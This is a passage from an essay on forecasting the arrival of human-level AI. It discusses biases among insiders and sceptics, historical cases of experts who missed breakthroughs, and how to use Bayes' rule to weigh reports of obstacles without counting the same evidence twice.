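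The AAAI result is good evidence that many researchers thought something was missing from the AI of early 2025, but it provides little evidence about how long companies would take to develop what was missing.

### Biases that come with being an insider

Working closely on one problem can distort a forecast in either direction. Someone who studies how agents lose track of their instructions constantly sees failures and may not know that another team has found a way to avoid them. But the same person may be too optimistic about their own project, as the planning fallacy predicts. People who work on a technique may also overestimate how much it is needed, which could explain some of the enthusiasm for symbolic methods in the AAAI survey.

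Self-selection can produce agreement before anyone has looked at the evidence. In *Thoughts on short timelines*, Baumann points out that people who expect AGI soon are much more likely to spend years thinking and talking about it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 computer science graduates expect human-level AI soon. If half of those 200 join AI companies, along with a tenth of the others, 56% of the companies' new staff will expect it soon. This majority exists on their first day, so it can't reflect anything they learned inside. Self-selection also makes universities more skeptical when researchers who think language models are a dead end stay there to work on something else.

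Surveys can also have a selection problem. Open Philanthropy found that most early surveys about human-level AI had questioned enthusiasts for the subject, groups made up mostly of people who weren't AI scientists, or whoever was convenient. It classed Hanson's informal sample as one of convenience. Only one survey, of the hundred most cited AI researchers, avoided all three problems.

Company leaders have a financial reason to predict early dates because, as Fortune notes, such predictions help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and energy. Sceptics can have a financial interest too. LeCun and Chollet both run companies trying to build an alternative to today's language models, and an academic who has spent twenty years on a rival method needs grants to continue. Both groups would have a reason to make their public forecasts whatever the truth was, so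 those forecasts are less informative, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

An official forecast can also hide disagreement. Redwood Research cautions that Anthropic's early date for powerful AI isn't necessarily the view of most of its employees. An employee who publicly gives a much later date than the company does probably isn't doing so to help it raise money. Similarly, a university researcher who has built a career on criticising language models is more persuasive when admitting that the models have improved, because the admission is unlikely to help that career.

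Employees can also claim to know things that outsiders can't check, such as how good the next model is. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data but then redacted much of the evidence, so even a formal study doesn't fully solve this problem. But it's easy to overrate how much employees learn from seeing models early. If they see a model six months before the public and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that model should have a horizon about three times as long as the best public one, which a trend forecaster already expects. Employees have important news only if the model is much better or worse than the trend predicts, and outsiders will be able to check that when the company releases it.

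### Does experience with software make people expect slower progress?

Some people think that years of building software teach a caution that AI enthusiasts lack. A chart that circulated among people interested in AI risk seemed to support this. Among the 16 well-known commentators it covered, those who had worked longer in commercial software tended to expect AI to take longer to go from roughly human level to far beyond it.

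This is very weak evidence. The chart's creator drew it because a few examples had already suggested the pattern, and then added people whose views and careers were easy to find. With 16 people, two unrelated quantities will show a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. Age could also explain the pattern, since younger people in the sample tended to expect a faster transition. The creator also counted Elon Musk as less experienced than Ben Goertzel, although Musk had run several engineering companies. And the chart concerned what happens after AI reaches human level, so it doesn't show when experienced programmers expect AI to reach that level.

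The claim is still sensible in one respect, because programmers get feedback on how long software projects take and learn that they usually run late. But that experience comes from projects run by people, and may not apply to a field where spending and computing power grow several-fold each year. Programmers also don't always learn the right lessons from their work. *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering* describes a study of Microsoft developers whose strong opinions about programming came mainly from personal experience and didn't necessarily match the data from their own projects.

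### Experts who missed a breakthrough

People who expect human-level AI soon often tell stories about experts who dismissed a technology just before it arrived. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, cites Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. In a speech in September 1933, Rutherford said that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in the newspaper and, by his own account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother Orville in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903.

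Both men understood what was going wrong. In the experiments Rutherford knew, scientists put in far more energy than they got out, because so few of the particles they fired hit a nucleus. A chain reaction avoids this problem because each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that can split others. Wright was discouraged because his 1901 glider had produced only about a third of the lift he had calculated. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel, measured lift for themselves and designed better wings. Wright's knowledge of the failure helped him fix it but hadn't helped him predict how soon he would.

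These stories are memorable because the experts were so spectacularly wrong. Counting how often experts miss a breakthrough would also require the duller cases:

| | The breakthrough came soon | It didn't come soon |
|---|---|---|
| **The expert expected it soon** | Leo Szilard on the chain reaction, 1934 | Homi Bhabha on fusion power, 1955; Herbert Simon on AI, 1965 |
| **The expert expected a long wait** | Ernest Rutherford, 1933; Wilbur Wright, 1901 | Most computer scientists in a 1973 survey on human-level AI |

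Bhabha, a physicist, predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In the 1973 survey that Open Philanthropy describes, almost all the computer scientists correctly expected human-level AI to take more than twenty years, but people rarely mention their forecasts.

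A few examples of each outcome can't show how common each one is, and the scored surveys of AI researchers are a fairer test. But the cases of Rutherford and Wright do show that an excellent scientist can sincerely see no way forward shortly before someone finds one. So we should expect to hear about serious obstacles even if human-level AI is near.

### How far a report should move a forecast

Baumann suggests asking how many people would believe AGI was near if it were far away, and how many would doubt it if it were near. Some people would believe it anyway, as they did during earlier waves of enthusiasm, and a few stubborn professors would doubt it to the very end. By the same reasoning, a reported obstacle is evidence that human-level AI is far away only to the extent that researchers would be more likely to report it if human-level AI were far away than if it were near.

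Bayes' rule turns this into a number:

new odds of "near" = old odds × (chance of the report if near ÷ chance of the report if far)

Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that human-level AI will arrive within ten years. She then hears that AI researchers report serious difficulties. She thinks there was a 98% chance of hearing this if human-level AI is more than ten years away, and a 90% chance if it is closer, because researchers work on unsolved problems. Her new odds are 0.90 to 0.98, so her probability of arrival within ten years falls from 50% to 48%. The difficulties may be real, but they barely change her forecast because she expected to hear about them either way.

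Suppose a sceptic predicts that a year from now, despite a large effort by several companies, the best agents will still need the same correction every week. The forecaster thinks this has a 20% chance of happening if human-level AI is near and a 60% chance if it is far. If the prediction comes true, the odds of "near" to "far" become 0.2 to 0.6, and her probability of "near" falls from 50% to 25%.

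The sceptic also took a risk, because success would count against him. The table shows the effect of both results, along with a prediction by a company leader who has a financial reason to sound optimistic. All the probabilities are illustrative.

| What the forecaster learns | Chance if near | Chance if far | New probability of "near" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers report serious difficulties | 90% | 98% | 48% |
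| A company leader predicts human-level AI soon | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Agents fail the test the sceptic named | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Agents pass it | 80% | 40% | 67% |

The final estimate depends on where the forecaster starts. If she was 90% sure that human-level AI was near, the failed test would lower her estimate only to 75%, while a starting estimate of 10% would fall to about 4%. The final estimate also depends on the two probabilities for the test, which are matters of judgement. If she thought that agents had a 40% chance of failing even if human-level AI was near, her estimate would fall from 50% to only 40%. It helps to write these numbers down before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that the failure was no surprise.

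#### Which obstacle reports should count

An obstacle report should move a forecast a lot only if it would be surprising in a world where human-level AI is near. A report that agents make mistakes would not be surprising. A report that agents still make a particular mistake after ten times as much training, and that none of the six methods tried helped, deserves much more weight because it is evidence of how hard the problem is to fix, which an insider is well placed to know. A report that the failure rate has halved with each new model is similar evidence, but it favours an earlier date.

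The missing ability must also matter for the forecaster's definition of human-level AI. If a forecast extends a trend that the obstacle has already been slowing, a report of that obstacle justifies a later date only if it shows that the obstacle is getting harder to overcome.

An insider's estimated date for human-level AI deserves some weight, especially if they have a record of accurate forecasts. Without such a record, it's usually more useful to ask what they have tried, what happened and what result over the next six months would surprise them. These questions are closer to the judgements on which they have had feedback.

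#### Counting the same evidence twice

Small updates become large if a forecaster repeats them. Suppose she hears twenty researchers say that AI has serious difficulties and lowers her probability each time, as if their reports were independent. Her probability would fall from 50% to 15%. But after the first few interviews she would already know that nearly every researcher says this, so the later ones should hardly change her mind.

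Specific reports can overlap too. After the failed test lowers her probability to 25%, a second researcher reports that agents also forget which mistakes a client complained about. If this is the same problem in different words, she should stay at 25%. If it is partly new, she might think that, given the first failure, the second had a 60% chance if human-level AI is near and an 80% chance if it is far. Her probability would then fall to 20%. If she treated it as completely new evidence, as strong as the first, her probability would fall to 10%.

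Optimistic assessments can also repeat evidence that a forecaster has already counted. If an engineer at an AI company expects human-level AI soon because of METR's chart, that opinion adds little for a forecaster who has already used the chart. It would add more if the engineer had based it on experiments that nobody outside the company had seen.

Forecasters can also count evidence twice when it has already shaped their starting estimate. Someone who settled on even odds after reading Karpathy's interview has already taken his list of obstacles into account, so lowering the odds again because of that list would be a mistake.
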